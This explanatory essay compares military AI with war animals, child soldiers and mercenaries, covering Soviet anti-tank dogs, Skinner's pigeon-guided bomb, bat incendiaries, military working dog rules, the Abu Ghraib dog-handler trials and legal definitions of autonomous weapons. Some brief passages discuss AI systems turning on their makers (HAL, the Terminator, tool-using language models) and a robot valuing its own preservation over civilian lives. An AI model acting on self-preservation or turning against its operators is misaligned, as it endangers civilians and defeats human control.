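# War animals, child soldiers and mercenaries as comparisons for military AI

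## Weapons, soldiers and the participants in between

Military AI is any AI system that armed forces use, from software that recognises a tank in a drone's video feed to a language model that drafts briefings for a general's staff. The term "autonomous weapon system" is narrower and means a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons, such as batteries that fire on incoming missiles unaided, have existed for decades, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

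Most writers picture military AI systems as either improved weapons or robot soldiers. A smaller number of philosophers, lawyers and officers compare them with trained animals, child soldiers and mercenaries, who take part in war but are not quite weapons or ordinary soldiers.

### Weapon or soldier

Whether military AI is compared to a weapon or a soldier has legal consequences, because the law of war controls the two by different means. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, a state has to determine whether a new weapon is compatible with international law. A weapon fails if by its nature it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, or if nobody can control its effects after launch. Recruits undergo no such review. The army trains them, explains what the laws of war forbid, and tries them if they break those laws. The legal scholar Rebecca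 Crootof writes in Just Security's *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal* that a weapon is itself lawful or unlawful, while for a soldier the distinction applies to conduct.

In Duck of Minerva's *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons* (2008), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued that "weapon" is the stricter label because it puts the burden of proof on the designers. Soldiers only have to try to tell civilians from fighters, and armies deploy them even though commanders cannot control their every move. If the law treated robots as soldiers, Carpenter reasoned, designers might only need to show that a robot would probably do better than a human. In Crootof's example, "soldier" is the stricter label. Autonomous systems pass as weapons because a commander can use them in a discriminating way, but they fail as soldiers because, as Crootof judged at the time, they cannot reliably tell a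 lawful target from an unlawful one.

Weapons and soldiers are judged by different tests, so a machine can pass as one and fail as the other. A machine that can pick out a warship on the open sea, but not a fighter in a crowd, passes as a weapon because it has a lawful use and its commander can confine it to that use. It would fail as a soldier, since soldiers have to deal with whoever turns up. A machine that recognises people well but sometimes behaves unpredictably would do better as a soldier than as a weapon, because its commander could not reliably confine it to a lawful use. This helps explain why, as Crootof observes, supporters and opponents of a ban both slip between the labels in good faith.

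### Who can answer, and whom one can wrong

A combatant is a member of a warring party's armed forces, who may lawfully fight but must obey the laws of war. For example, a conscript who shoots an enemy rifleman in battle commits no crime, but he does if the rifleman has surrendered.

A moral agent is a being that can understand and follow moral reasons and can therefore deserve blame or praise. A pilot who turns back after seeing a school beside the target is acting as a moral agent. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can deserve blame, such as a baby, or a dog whose owner starves it. Most adults are both agents and patients. Moral status covers what a being may do, what it must answer for and what it can claim from others.

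People are liable to attack if they have lost their ordinary moral protection, so that attacking them does not wrong them. A gunman firing into a market is liable to attack, unlike the shoppers. Moral liability does not always match the law, which allows combatants on both sides to shoot at each other. Some philosophers deny that a soldier resisting an unjust invasion has lost any moral protection. The idea may not be useful for machines, since an attacker can wrong a machine only if it is a moral patient, meaning that its interests matter morally.

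Finally, a responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility. For example, a drone might kill a family even though its designers, its operator and the commander all took proper care and could not have foreseen it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow based his case against autonomous weapons on such gaps.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Discussions usually start from the US definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. The definition includes weapons whose attacks a supervisor can stop, as long as the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to attack only a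 single target or specific group that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

The directive's 2023 text is probably still in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. The order also requires a yearly review of the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a hurried revision would compress testing or reduce the room for human judgement. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a philosophical draft dated 3 November, still quotes the 2023 wording as the US definition, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that it stands.

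Lundgren and Wood object that this wording, read literally, covers far more than machines. It includes combat assault dogs, which select and attack targets without further input, and the bats that an American wartime project planned to load with incendiaries. If one thinks of an army as a system made up of smaller systems, an infantryman qualifies too. They propose requiring that the weapon be "machine-based" and adding "if properly functioning", so that a broken weapon stays covered by the rules while it awaits repair.

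That is a sensible fix for a regulator, but the overreach shows that a dog, an infantryman and a machine can all select and attack a target unaided. That ability therefore cannot be what makes the infantryman punishable or the dog's suffering matter.

In 2026, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on a definition close to the American one, but added the condition that the system can attack in a way that causes death. Lundgren and Wood think this is also too broad, because an interceptor built only to hit missiles meets the condition if its debris can fall on a town. They would rather ask whether the designers built the weapon to kill.

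### Three kinds of system

"Military AI" covers machines that have little in common, so a comparison that suits one may be silly for another.

The first case is a munition that is launched towards an area and finds its own target near the end of its flight, when a seeker in its nose locks on to something and steers. It destroys itself on its first mission. The Pentagon classes fire-and-forget homing missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile would seem to be autonomous if a crew fired it over a valley to hit whatever tank it met, because the crew would not have selected a particular target it knew about.

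Because a reusable machine comes back, the soldiers who work beside it learn how it behaves and can come to rely on it. It might be a ground robot that enters a building ahead of a squad, or a drone that flies as a pilot's wingman. Crootof mentions ALPHA, a program that beat a retired US Air Force colonel in simulated flights. Its makers designed it to assist pilots, either by advising them or by flying protective aircraft alongside them. The directive does not apply to a reusable machine that carries no weapon.

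A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply. It can serve an army as an adviser, summarising reports or proposing options for a person to act on. With access to tools, it can also work as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks by itself, such as searching files, sending messages or running code. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it appears not to cover a model that ranks possible targets for a staff officer, even if the officer nearly always accepts the ranking. CSIS argues for closing this gap by treating the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

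The boundary is also blurry for systems that carry no weapons. Lundgren and Wood point out that a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them tailored propaganda does, in a literal sense, select and engage targets. They see no use in classing it with a missile-armed drone, which seems right. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan similarly worries that people routinely use newer terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised", "lethal autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably.

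### How a comparison works, and how it fails

An argument from analogy applies a conclusion about a familiar case, such as child soldiers, to a machine because the two share some feature. The argument works only if that feature is the reason the conclusion holds for child soldiers. Other resemblances don't strengthen it, however many there are.

The comparison between child soldiers and military AI holds for blame but not for the ban on recruitment. We hesitate to blame a nine-year-old with a rifle because he does not understand enough of what he is doing. Present weapons do not understand what they are doing either, so the conclusion about blame applies to them too. But the law also forbids recruiting children, because of what fighting does to them, and fighting does not harm a missile in that way. Crootof accepts the likeness on liability but rejects the comparison for this reason, while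 allowing that there might be reason to keep the machines out of war for the sake of the humans who interact with them.

Two cases can share the relevant feature and still differ in a way that makes the inference unsound, and people more often neglect to check for this. Training a dog badly affects only that dog, while a software fault is present in every copy, perhaps thousands at once. A level of unpredictability that seems tolerable in a dog might therefore not be tolerable in a fleet of machines.

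In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker compares autonomous weapons to animals and contracted combatants (a neutral name for mercenaries and armed private contractors), but only on questions of trust, control and motive. The only published objections to dogs as weapons that Baker knows of concern the dogs' safety and well-being. Baker sets these aside because the well-being of autonomous weapons is not at issue in the book. This is a fair way to use an analogy, provided nobody later cites it as evidence that machines have no welfare, since the comparison assumes that from the start.

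Baker uses the same test to argue against comparisons with science fiction. Baker expects many real autonomous weapons to run on fairly ordinary algorithms, but readers who hear "autonomous weapon" think of the Terminator, or of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both have minds that rival ours and turn on the people around them. The films therefore raise the wrong question. If a machine were as clever as HAL, we would have to decide whether the machine itself should answer for what it did. Nearly everyone agrees that an ordinary autonomous weapon cannot, and the worry is that perhaps no human can either.

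Baker thought AI that could turn on its makers was nowhere near, but that is much less safe to assume now that language models can plan and act across many subjects. HAL has no body and runs things on behalf of a crew, so it is not an absurd comparison for a model with access to an army's tools. It is still useless as a comparison for a missile with a seeker, which is mostly what Baker had in mind.

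### Four questions

If a comparison depends on particular features, it helps to ask about each one separately, and four are enough for most purposes. A rifle has none of them and an adult volunteer has all four. The answers are mixed for dogs, children and hired guards, which makes those cases interesting.

*Can it choose in ways its sender did not fix?* Lundgren and Wood distinguish making choices, as humans do, from executing processes, which they consider all that machines have ever done. They regard this as settled, but the question here doesn't depend on it. It is only whether the sender's instructions leave open what will happen. They leave nothing open for a torpedo on a set bearing, but they do for a dog loose in a dark house or a munition with six vehicles in view. Instructions can leave more or less open, and this affects how much the sender could have foreseen.

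Whether a machine understands enough to deserve blame is close to the question criminal courts ask when they look for mens rea, the guilty state of mind that a conviction requires. Lundgren and Wood tie agency to the capacity to take responsibility for genuine choices, which courts recognise in ordinary adults but not in young children. They conclude that only science-fiction machines would have it. This is plainly right for a missile, whose seeker has only matched a shape when it recognises a red cross and holds fire. A language model is a harder case, because it can explain at length why hospitals have protection, and people disagree about whether producing the explanation amounts to understanding it.

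*Can anyone wrong it?* This is a separate question from blame, as the starved dog shows, and the answer affects more than how an army should treat its own equipment. Carpenter quotes the law professor Kenneth Anderson, who asks whether a robot should attach any value to its own preservation when that would lead to civilian deaths. Many people think a soldier may shift some risk on to others to stay alive, because the soldier's life matters too. If a machine is not a moral patient, it has no such claim, and an army that lets it shoot early to save itself is risking civilian lives to protect property.

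*Does it have a motive of its own for fighting?* A motive is more than a goal. A homing missile has a goal that engineers gave it, whereas a mercenary wants money and will still want it after the contract ends. Roboticists who expected machines to obey the laws of war better than people argued that a robot would never kill out of hatred or revenge. A robot would not take a bribe either, but it can still serve the wrong side if an enemy hacks it or if the company that built it has interests that differ from the army's.

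## Dogs, pigeons and bats used as guided weapons in the Second World War

For most of the Second World War, electronic devices that could home in on a target were crude or did not exist, so some armed forces tried animals instead. The Red Army sent dogs carrying explosives under German tanks. In the United States, psychologists trained pigeons to steer a glide bomb, and the military spent about two years on a plan to drop bats carrying tiny firebombs over Japanese cities, but neither weapon was used in battle.

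### Soviet anti-tank dogs

Soviet trainers fed the dogs only underneath tanks or tracked tractors, so that they would look for food under tanks when hungry. Before an attack, the handler, who directed the dog and was responsible for how it was used, strapped on a saddle carrying up to 12 kilograms of TNT and an upright wooden lever about 20 centimetres long. When the dog crawled under a tank, the hull pushed the lever back and set off the charge, killing the dog. *The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026) compares Soviet archives with German reports and memoirs to find out how well this worked.

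An earlier version did not require the dog to die. Bezuglov's *Unknown Weapon of the Red Army* (2023) describes trials that began in 1934, in which an aircraft dropped crates of dogs by parachute near an airfield outside Moscow. The dogs climbed out, ran to parked aircraft, a railway line or a fuel store, and released a six-kilogram charge there within about 40 seconds. When a German shepherd called Nelly lost her charge too early, she picked it up in her teeth and carried it the rest of the way.

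In March 1935 the Soviet army tested ways of protecting its own tanks, in case an enemy used dogs too. Engineers fitted light tanks with nets, a spinning shaft of wooden rods and a wire mesh carrying up to 10,000 volts, and a platoon of 26 dogs attacked them. The mesh failed because a dog running at an oncoming tank was already past the wire when the shock took effect. The devices could not guarantee the tank's survival in 75 per cent of cases. Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014) translates a Soviet report that a dog blew up a moving MS-1, an old Soviet tank, in trials of 1939–40.

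In October 1941, as German troops approached Moscow, the Red Army ordered companies of dogs to Mozhaisk, Volokolamsk and other threatened sectors. Tank Archives' *Tank Dogs in Combat* (2014) translates the order. A Captain Vinogradsky reported on one unit's results on 16 October. Most of the dogs ran back as soon as their handlers released them and tried to jump into the Soviet trenches, causing six accidents among the infantry. Nine, frightened by shellfire, looked for shelter in craters and gullies. German soldiers shot three others and carried them off. Perhaps four dogs exploded near German tanks, but Vinogradsky had no proof that they destroyed any. Szewczyk notes that the historian who published the report gave no archive reference for it.

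The evidence that dogs ran to Soviet tanks is weaker. Erhard Raus, a German general whose memoirs Szewczyk quotes, repeated reports that dogs fleeing German fire had several times taken cover under Russian tanks and blown them up. But the Red Army evidently thought the danger was real, because its instructions from about March 1943 prohibited using the dogs in joint operations with Soviet armour.

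Popular accounts blame the dogs' sense of smell, saying that they had trained on Soviet tanks with diesel engines, whereas German tanks ran on petrol. This explanation does not fit the 1935 trials, in which the light tanks also had petrol engines, although trainers may have used diesel tanks by 1941. Raus's account requires only that a dog was frightened and had learned to go underneath tanks.

Soviet statistics credit the dogs with 304 tanks at an average of 13 dogs per tank, or nearly 4,000 dogs in all. Bezuglov repeats a figure of more than 300 tanks for 1941 and 1942 alone. Szewczyk finds the total inflated because units counted half-tracks as tanks and included vehicles knocked out with grenades, petrol bottles and anti-tank rifles. At Stalingrad, for example, a private in a dog unit sent his dog at one tank and stopped a second with a bundle of grenades. At Kursk in 1943, a dog battalion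 claimed at least a dozen tanks, but its men could not inspect the wrecks, which lay on German-held ground.

The official totals are inconsistent, giving 192 vehicles for 1941 and 1942 and 48 for 1943, but only 230 for the whole period up to May 1944. Hans von Luck, a German officer, described a dog damaging an armoured vehicle, so some attacks did work. German sources rarely mention such losses, though crews may have blamed some of them on ordinary mines. Szewczyk judges that the dogs had minimal effect on moving vehicles and offers no corrected total.

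### Project Pigeon

*Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), a memoir by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes an attempt to have a trained bird steer a bomb from inside its nose. In 1940 Skinner harnessed a pigeon so that it could move only its head and neck, and connected its head movements to the motors of a hoist. The bird learned to guide the hoist across a room to a bull's-eye and eat grain from the centre. Government scientists turned the idea down, but the food company General Mills took it up and in June 1943 won a modest government contract to develop a homing device. The device was meant for the Pelican, a winged glider bomb whose guidance equipment left no room for explosives.

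The final design worked in a loop:

1. A lens in the nose threw an image of the ground on to a translucent plate in front of the pigeon.
2. The pigeon pecked at the target in the image. Skinner's team had taught it to do so by rewarding it with grain, and had then made the rewards so rare that it would peck for minutes without one.
3. Each peck briefly opened four air valves around the edge of the plate. A peck in the centre let in equal amounts of air on all sides, and the bomb kept its course.
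4. If the target's image drifted even a quarter of an inch off centre, the pecks let in more air on one side. The difference in pressure became a steering correction, which brought the image back towards the centre.

The weapon's nose had room for three pigeons, each with its own lens and plate, and the steering signal combined their pecks so that one bird's pause would not disrupt the steering. If two ships were in view, the birds might peck at different ones. Skinner's team therefore devised a system that punished whichever bird disagreed with the other two, which would then switch to their ship.

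The pigeons did well in tests on the ground. One kept an imaginary missile on a street intersection in an aerial map for five minutes, although pausing for a second or two would have lost the target. The team taught the birds to ignore patches that stood for clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and got them used to vibration and pistol shots. By December 1943 three birds could steer a simulator to follow a target moving around a room. Skinner does not describe any flight with a pigeon in control.

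In January 1944 the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development refused to extend the contract. Skinner's team appealed, but a specialist in control systems predicted that the bomb would swing wildly and lose its target. Skinner replied that this had not happened in the simulator. At the final hearing the team brought a box containing a live pigeon that had been in harness for 35 hours. When the committee took off the lid, the bird went on pecking accurately, and the scientists struggled not to laugh. The committee's stated reason for refusing was that the project would delay others with "more immediate promise of combat application".

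Skinner was not a neutral source, but the Navy revived the work after the war, and its tests gave the idea some support. A single pigeon occasionally lost its target, but the birds generally tracked surprisingly well. Some of the original pigeons still struck the right target after six years without practice.

### Project X-Ray

Lytle Adams, a Pennsylvania dentist, had just visited the bat caves at Carlsbad in New Mexico when he heard about Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 he wrote to President Roosevelt proposing that bats carry firebombs to Japan, where most houses were made of wood and paper. Roosevelt passed the letter on, adding that Adams was "not a nut".

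HistoryNet's article adapted from Robert Neer's history of napalm gives the fullest account of the bat bomb's development. Louis Fieser, the chemist who invented napalm, designed a 17.5-gram bomb with a timer for a bat that weighed 10 or 11 grams. Handlers would cool the bats until they hibernated and pack 1,030 of them into each bomb casing. A bomber could carry 25 casings. After the drop, a parachute would open, and the bats would wake in the warmer air and fly off to roost in dark places. According to the Air Force Test Center's *May 2, 1943*, the planners expected them to settle in eaves and attics within 20 to 40 miles before the timers went off.

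In the first test, in California in May 1943, many bats fell to the ground without opening their wings. Fieser concluded that the team had frozen them to death. The researchers then moved to a newly built airfield near Carlsbad. According to HistoryNet, Fieser armed six chilled bats there with live bombs on 15-minute timers so that Army photographers could film him. The sun woke the bats and they flew off. Fifteen minutes later a barracks caught fire, followed by the control tower, offices and hangars. The base commander arrived with three fire engines, but guards kept him out because the project was secret.

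The National Park Service's *Bat Bombs and Balloons on Fire* tells the same story, in which most of the airfield's buildings were destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bat Bombers* (1990) blames a careless handler who left a door open, and limits the damage to a hangar and a general's car. The Army's secret report mentions only that a fire destroyed much of the test material.

The Army gave up the bat project, but the Marines continued it. In December 1943 they tested the bats on replica Japanese and German villages in Utah. They attached dummy bombs to the bats, then placed live ones by hand where the bats had landed. Fieser calculated that bats started fires about 3.7 times as efficiently as ordinary incendiary bombing. The project cost about $2 million and ended in 1944. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Admiral Ernest King cancelled it on learning that the bats would not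 be ready for combat until mid-1945. HistoryNet finds no definitive explanation, and quotes a government chemist on "uncertainties involved in the behavior of the animal".

### Hipple's argument from long acceptance

Matthew Hipple, a US naval officer, argued in The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) that a war dog already meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood treated this as a flaw in the definition, but Hipple sees it as a reason to stop worrying about autonomous weapons. Armies have used war dogs since about 600 BC, when King Alyattes of Lydia, in what is now Turkey, set his dogs on invaders. Hipple adds that mechanical autonomy is old too, citing an American pilotless aircraft project of the First World War and the Bat, a radar-guided bomb of 1944 unrelated to Adams's bats.

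Hipple also argues that machines are safer than dogs. Engineers decide how a machine will choose its targets, whereas training only partly controls a dog's instincts, and the dog may revert to them at a critical moment. Newer weapons also combine several kinds of sensor and should tell targets apart better than older missiles that simply flew toward heat.

A practice is not right just because armies have long accepted it. Spanish conquerors set war dogs on defenceless people in the Americas, which is part of the same history as Alyattes and is now notorious for its cruelty. Hipple writes that "mere autonomy is a land-mine", yet more than 160 states joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Several states bordering Russia have since left the treaty for military reasons, but nobody there argued that long use made mines acceptable.

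Long use can support the more modest claim that people have learned how to live with a practice and where it goes wrong. On this point, the history of these animals is less reassuring than Hipple suggests. The Red Army restricted its dogs to places without Soviet tanks, German soldiers shot every dog they saw, and the Americans abandoned the bats partly because they were unpredictable.

Hipple has a better argument from consistency. If we accept that a dog may attack without a person approving each bite, we can object to a machine doing something similar only if the two differ in a way that matters. Hipple claims that people control machines more tightly than dogs, which, if true, would rule out the most obvious difference. The claim is true of a mine or a simple heat-seeker. It is much less true of software that has learned to recognise vehicles from thousands of pictures, because its engineers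 choose the pictures but not the rule the software learns from them, which puts them in much the same position as a dog trainer.

### The munitions that the animals resemble

The anti-tank dog resembles a munition that finds its own target near the end of its flight. Its autonomy depended on when the handler released it. At Kursk each handler covered a strip of ground 100 to 120 metres wide and released the dog when a tank came within about 100 metres. If that was the only tank in sight, the handler had in effect chosen it, and a missile fired this way would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules. A dog released among several tanks chose its own target. The Soviet ban on using dogs near friendly armour served the same purpose as the American rule that crews should keep everything but the chosen targets out of a missile's view.

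Pigeons are closer to a missile that locks on to an image. Skinner planned to train some birds on particular targets from reconnaissance photographs, so people would pick the target and the bird would only follow it. Other birds would learn a whole class of targets, such as ships at sea. If there were two ships below, the birds would determine which one the bomb hit, and people would have chosen only the kind of target.

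Adams's bats could act on their own, but they could not recognise a target. They looked for somewhere dark to sleep, whether in a house or an arms factory. Planners could choose the city but not which buildings would burn, so the bats were an area weapon. Today a lawyer reviewing such a weapon would probably reject it because nobody could direct it at a military target or limit its effects.

### Learning the wrong cue

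The dogs' training gave them no reason to tell friend from enemy. Every tank with food underneath was presumably Soviet or captured, and a dog that ran to any tank got the same food as one that ran only to German tanks. Trials could not expose this fault because the testers wanted the dogs to attack Soviet tanks, as the dogs that got past nets and electric wire did in 1935.

Recognition software can go wrong in the same way. In a well-known story, an army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks in photographs. The network instead learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because all the pictures with tanks were taken in the same weather. This may never have happened. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes an email in which the computer scientist Ed Fredkin traces the story to a comment he made from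 the audience at a talk decades earlier.

In one well-documented case, researchers found that a program trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal marker in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the program could predict it fairly well even though it had learned little about the disease. It would have passed any test on more scans from the same hospitals.

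The diesel story, if true, would closely match the X-ray case, because the dogs would have learned a smell that happened to go with food. If the dogs simply learned to run to tanks, the trainers taught them the right thing but left out an important distinction. To fix the first fault, trainers would need to vary the irrelevant detail, for example by putting food under both petrol and diesel tanks. To fix the second, they would need to include examples of what to leave alone, such as Soviet tanks with no food underneath. Skinner's pigeons learned to concentrate on one target while another was in view, so at least some animals can learn this kind of distinction.

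The harm from a wrong cue also depends on what happens when the animal or machine responds to it. Skinner repeats a story that, in the First World War, British submarines released food in the English Channel so that gulls would learn to follow submarines. The gulls followed both German and British ones. This did little harm because the gulls only showed watchers on shore where to look, but when a dog carrying explosives made the same mistake, it blew up the wrong tank.

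Sara Beery, who teaches machine learning at MIT, told students in 2024 that handling data unlike the training data was one of the field's biggest open challenges. Models have improved a great deal since, but the problem is hard to avoid in war. An army may have few pictures of the enemy's newest vehicles, and the enemy has good reason to disguise them. A sensible test would use vehicles, weather and camouflage that the software's makers had not seen, including many friendly vehicles.

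### One fault in every copy

Trainers taught the anti-tank dogs individually, over five or six months according to Bezuglov, and the Soviet instructions called for practice at least twice a week because the dogs forgot their training. The results varied from dog to dog, whereas copies of a program all make the same mistake when given the same picture. When four dogs attacked two flamethrower tanks in the 1935 trials, three pressed on and one did not.

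A majority vote among Skinner's three pigeons would be more reliable than a single bird if their mistakes were unrelated. If each bird were wrong one time in ten, at least two of the three would be wrong about 2.8 per cent of the time. Three copies of one program with the same error rate, looking at the same picture, would all make the same mistakes, so the majority would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy.

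Animals' errors are not fully independent either. Dogs trained on Soviet tanks would all have been unable to tell them from German ones, however different their temperaments. Still, a dog unit could discover the problem after a few bad attacks and stop, as the Red Army seems to have done. An army that launches a thousand identical munitions in an hour may not have time to stop, and an enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools one of them can fool the rest.

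Hipple counts easy copying as an advantage of machines, and is partly right. Engineers can test one copy very thoroughly and learn about all of them, and a correction can reach the whole fleet quickly. Dogs have to be retrained one by one, and some that the Red Army switched to finding mines reportedly kept diving under tanks until the end of the war. But copying also multiplies the harm a bad system does. That is a reason to test a machine more before its first use than anyone would test a single dog, and to limit how many are deployed until people have seen how they behave in combat.

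Another difference is that dogs feel fear and munitions do not. Many of the dogs failed because gunfire terrified them. Smoke or jamming can throw a munition off course, but engineers can measure those effects in advance far more easily than they can predict what a dog will do under shellfire.

The dogs and pigeons could also suffer, and the people running the projects treated that as a minor matter. Skinner called the question of whether people had a right to use animals in this way "a peace-time luxury", given what Nazi Germany was doing, and described the animals as readily expendable. The Army used more than 6,000 bats in its experiments. Near Moscow in November 1941, a German radio operator counted 42 dead dogs in the snow after a single advance. An army's obligations to its animals are a separate question, but replacing the anti-tank dogs with machines would at least have spared the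 dogs.

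## Working dogs and dolphins under a human handler

A modern military dog works beside the same handler on one mission after another, unlike the Soviet anti-tank dogs, which ran off alone and died on their first mission. Armies have detailed rules for the partnership between dog and handler, and several writers on military AI think autonomous machines need something similar.

### How a dog team works

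The Department of Defense directive *DoD Military Working Dog (MWD) Program* (2011, last changed in 2020) defines a team as one trained dog and one trained handler. A dog normally goes out only with its handler. An Air Force squadron in Texas trains the dogs and the handlers. Some dogs learn to patrol, which includes biting, some learn to find drugs or explosives by smell, and some do both patrol and detection. No dog may learn to find both drugs and explosives, presumably because the handler has to know which it has found.

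The Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022) requires every handler to complete the military's own course, whatever their rank or experience with police dogs. Each handler should have one dog, or at most two if the unit is short of people. The handler grooms the dog, checks its health daily and keeps a log of its work. A new team has 90 days to reach the required standard. Patrol dogs then repeat the test at least once a year, and detection dogs every 180 days.

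Much of the patrol test checks whether the dog stops on command. The dog has to obey basic commands from 50 feet away, with no more than one correction for every five commands. On the command "GET 'EM", it must chase a person wearing an arm protector, bite, and hold on for at least ten seconds until it hears "OUT". In another exercise, the handler calls "OUT" during the chase, and the dog must not bite, whatever the person does. If a dog fails one of these biting exercises, the squadron commander must issue a written ban on using it for force until it passes.

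Explosives dogs need 95 per cent accuracy in their tests and drug dogs 90 per cent. A detection dog that goes 30 days without practising on every substance it is certified for loses its certification until it has retrained. Dogs and handlers are certified as a pair, so a dog with a new handler has to demonstrate its skills again. If a handler is killed or badly hurt, nobody else can quickly take over the dog without a marked drop in performance.

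The squadron commander decides how to employ the dogs, but the handler decides whether to release one at a person. The Air Force classes a bite as less-lethal force and allows it only as a last resort. Before releasing the dog, the handler has to make sure it has identified the right person and, if there is time, shout a warning, which abroad must also be given in the local language. The handler may not release the dog at someone in a crowd, or at someone out of sight unless handler and dog are searching an empty building. If children are present, release is the last step before deadly force. The handler then follows the dog as closely as possible and calls it off if the person stops, surrenders or disappears from view.

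Working dogs sometimes bite without a command. Trainers teach them to attack again if a suspect they have caught makes a sudden move, and some dogs will defend a handler in danger. Handlers therefore have to warn people that the dog may bite without an order. The Air Force presumably tolerates this because the handler is close by and people usually survive a bite.

### The Abu Ghraib dog handlers

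In late 2003 and early 2004, American soldiers, including the Army dog handlers Sergeants Michael Smith and Santos Cardona, abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. According to the appeal ruling in *United States v. Smith* (2010), Smith's handler course had taught him to keep his dog fifteen feet away from people or muzzle it. The prison used dogs mainly to deter escapes and riots.

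Smith let his unmuzzled Belgian shepherd, Marco, bark in a prisoner's face during an interrogation and pull a hood off the prisoner's head with its teeth. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Smith*, a summary for law students, he also chose on his own to let the dog bark close to two imprisoned juveniles. Witnesses testified that Smith and Cardona competed to make prisoners soil themselves.

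A court-martial tried Smith in March 2006. The jury convicted him on six counts: two of maltreating detainees and one each of conspiracy, dereliction of duty, assault and an indecent act (JURIST, 2006). The judge then dismissed one as a duplicate, according to The New York Sun's *Abu Ghraib Dog Handler Guilty of Torture*. It was probably the assault, because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010) did not list that among his convictions. Smith could have received eight and a half years. The court gave him 179 days' confinement, a bad-conduct discharge, demotion to private and a pay cut of $750 a month for three months, according to a CNN report in Truthdig's *Abu Ghraib Dog Handler Gets Six Months*.

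Cardona's trial followed about two months later. The jury convicted him of dereliction of duty and aggravated assault for letting his dog bark in the face of a kneeling prisoner, as Fox News' *Army Dog Handler Gets 90 Days Hard Labor for Abu Ghraib Actions* reported. Another soldier, who was not an interrogator, had asked him to do it. The jury acquitted Cardona of unlawfully having his dog bite a detainee. It also acquitted him of conspiring with another handler in a contest to frighten prisoners, so the two juries disagreed about the contest. He had faced up to three and a half years, but was sentenced to 90 days of hard labour, demotion to specialist and a fine of $600 a month for a year, according to Human Rights First's *Sentence Imposed*.

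Both men said they had followed orders. Smith's lawyers argued that he believed he was meant to soften up prisoners for questioning. On appeal, they argued that the judge should have told the jury about the defence of obeying a lawful order. The appeals court upheld the convictions in February 2010. It found that he had not been ordered to use the dog in interrogations by anyone with the authority to give that order. A separate opinion in *United States v. Smith* added that, for this defence, a reasonable belief that an order is lawful does not make it lawful.

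Colonel Thomas Pappas, who commanded military intelligence at the prison, bore some of the responsibility. He had authorised dogs for one interrogation without asking his superiors. JURIST's *Ex-Abu Ghraib intel officer says no clear rules for dog use* (2006) reports that he testified under immunity that he regretted not setting firmer rules. The Army did not try him, but he received a written reprimand and lost $8,000 in pay, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Major General Geoffrey Miller was also alleged to have recommended dogs for interrogations during a visit in 2003, but the eleven soldiers convicted by the end of Cardona's trial were all of low rank.

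The U.S. *Army Regulation 190-12* (1993) listed controlling prisoners of war as a use for dogs but contained no specific rules for it. The Pentagon banned dogs from interrogations in November 2005, and the 2011 directive keeps the ban.

In *When Robots Go To War*, Warren and Hillas conclude that handlers are personally responsible for what their dogs do, and that whoever oversees an armed robot should be responsible in the same way. They also propose that a second person watch the overseer in real time, because courts-martial come too late to help the victims. Such monitoring was never practical for dogs, but it would be for robots, because an army can track their movements.

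This case is easier than the ones that worry critics of autonomous weapons. Marco did what Smith wanted, so the court could treat the dog much like a stick. Suppose instead that a handler releases a dog at a gunman and it bites a bystander. If the handler released it into a crowd, he broke a rule meant to prevent this. If he followed every rule, the bite came from a risk the Air Force had knowingly accepted, and it's not obvious that anyone deserves punishment.

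### Roff's dolphins

Smith held the leash, but many autonomous weapons would operate far from any human. In Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016), Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, therefore compares them to the US Navy's bottlenose dolphins and sea lions. The Navy trains these animals to find mines, recover objects and, occasionally, intercept divers. The trainer sends the animal into open water, where it works unseen and adapts to what it finds without further direction.

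Roff had just hosted a meeting of governments, companies and academics on "meaningful human control", the standard many states want for autonomous weapons. Roff argues that the Navy's animals already meet that standard. The dolphin and the trainer work as a team, and the human's job is to get the training, certification and choice of mission right. Trainers must also be certified and supervised, so when something goes wrong, investigators can look for the cause in several places, and the animal is unlikely to be the only one at fault.

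Roff also draws on *Florida v. Harris*, in which the US Supreme Court accepted that a drug dog's certification and continued training can make its alert sufficient grounds for a search. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that learns could not simply be stored until needed, as a shell can. It would need constant training in realistic conditions, and a single legal review before purchase would not be enough. Roff calls such weapons "deciding munitions" and thinks they are "closer to the dolphin than they are to the landmine".

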